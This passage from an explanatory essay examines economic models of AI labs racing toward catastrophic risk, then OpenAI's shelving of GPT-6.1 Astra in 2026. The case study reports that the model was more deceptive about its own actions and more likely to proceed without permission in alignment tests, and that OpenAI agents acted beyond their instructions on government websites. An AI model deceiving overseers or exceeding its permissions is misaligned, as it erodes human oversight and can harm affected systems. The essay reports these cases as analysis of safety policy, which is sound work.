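| A firm that treats its rival as frozen (upper limit) | 3.5 years | 78% |

The first row is the single-owner benchmark, which follows from the paper's formula for a joint stop. The "monopolist" goes further because it can still take the remaining customers of a rival stuck at the starting point. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that rivalry can add a great deal of risk even when both firms are rational and perfectly informed.

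### Slow news and distrust

If news travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind while its unsuspecting rival keeps going and the danger remains. A long enough delay makes an endless race possible, in which each firm continues because the other does and disaster is certain. In a second illustration, however, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years, and even then both firms might stop.

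Distrust does more damage. Suppose that news takes two years on average, that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and that the other numbers are the same as in the second illustration. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, the only outcome is an endless race. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop together immediately or race forever. Above 17%, a firm can gain by stopping first, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50%, the chance that two firms willing to stop would race forever is at most about 4%.

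Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help firms stop. At a trust level of 8%, the firms could stop together if the news took three years to arrive, but not if it took one, because each would prefer to wait for confirmation that the other had stopped. If the news took six months, stopping first would become worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to countries. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A Chinese developer who believed this would have little reason to stop first. But in the same week, Trump had agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers.

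### What spending figures could reveal about these conditions

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that both firms move at a fixed speed, so it does not include computing. If more computing doubled that speed, and the risk of each step stayed the same, the firms would stop at the same level of technology but reach it in half the time. A spending race would then not lead them to take more total risk, but it would leave everyone else less time to prepare.

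Capital spending is a poor way to detect a halt in AI training, because a company that had stopped all training would still have customers to serve and might keep building computing capacity for them. The power used at a training site, or the split of a company's compute between research and customers, would be better evidence.

Spending is more useful for judging whether a stop is permanent, as the model assumes. A company that pauses training but keeps buying chips can easily resume, while one that also cancels its orders has made resuming harder. Permanence matters because the upper limit on the race no longer holds without it. Threats to resume could prolong the race, or could persuade both firms to stop early. Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows firms to pause and resume. In it, safety knowledge advances steadily at less than the firms' top speed,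 and firms that stay level with it face no risk. Starting from that level, two firms earn more by keeping pace with safety than by both racing if:

disaster rate > (1 − safety speed) × profit growth from joint progress

If racing together raises each firm's profit by 25% a year and safety research moves at a fifth of the firms' top speed, the disaster rate has to exceed 20% a year for restraint to be attractive. If safety research moves at half of top speed, the rate has to exceed only 12.5%. Computing that speeds up safety research would therefore make restraint more attractive, but it would not guarantee restraint, since both racing and pacing can be stable at intermediate levels of risk.

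Spending figures don't measure the disaster rate. Revenue figures are better evidence than capital spending of how progress affects profit. How quickly models lose revenue share on OpenRouter suggests that developers have strong reasons to keep advancing.

### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Gan divides the pressure on three racing labs into parts. The measure is how much one more month of delay must cut cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) before a lab will accept it. Labs under a common rule would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25%. A racing lab demands about 8.3%, made up as follows:

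- Impatience: 0.25%, because later income is worth less.
- Shared danger: 0.5%, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.
- The contest: 7.5%, because arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership.

Gan then removes the last two parts in turn:

| What remains besides impatience | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
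| Contest and shared danger | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The two forces strengthen each other, so the contest's importance depends on whether it is removed before or after the other force. Removing it first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. Removing it second closes 39%. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

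These figures cannot show that a contest exists, because Gan set the contest's strength so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. OpenAI's reported compute split in 2025 matches Gan's assumption of half, but OpenAI might have chosen that split even without rivals.

In the model, building does appear to weaken caution in one way. A lab's compute keeps growing during a pause, so the lab resumes with more and makes up some of the lost time. By Gan's formulas, a lab that stopped capability research for the first six of the 18 months would finish only 2.4 months late, while a six-month pause starting after month 15 would delay it by 5.2 months. The lab could still use either pause for safety research.

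In Gan's model, labs also offset part of any gain in safety by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept their pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. However, Gan assumes that safety knowledge does not grow faster as total compute grows, which leaves out the main way a building boom could help.

One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

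### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before companies signed the accord, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model could complete difficult tasks with less human help than its predecessors. But in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, it was more deceptive about its own actions and more likely to go ahead without permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

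OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models three days earlier, after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on government websites. Condon reports that this was its second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face in July.

Construction for OpenAI continued throughout, and Oracle, which is paying for much of it, raised more money in October. OpenAI was therefore still adding computing while taking more care with its models. This suggests that heavy spending does not always make a company careless, even one losing as much money as OpenAI.

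Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI little, though. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, so it had new products to sell. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised revenue by 10%, each month without it cost about $330 million, less than a tenth of the company's monthly operating loss. The wait was also short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195*.

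Outside pressure may also have mattered. Lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its restraint but objects that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

The episode also does not rule out that competition weakened safety before September. OpenAI's agents had caused trouble over the summer, so its earlier safeguards were inadequate. The company may have neglected them to keep up with rivals, or it may have misjudged the danger.

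Holding back a release could make mutual restraint harder if development continues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that a longer gap between building a capability and deploying it lets a firm gain a larger hidden lead before its rival can respond. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had better safeguards, and it expects its future models to be more capable than the one it dropped.

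The case is weakest as evidence about debt, since most of OpenAI's obligations are not yet due. If OpenAI shelved a major model in 2029, with rent due on several gigawatts of data center capacity in Ohio and no recent release to sell instead, that would be much better evidence that a company with large financial commitments can still be careful.
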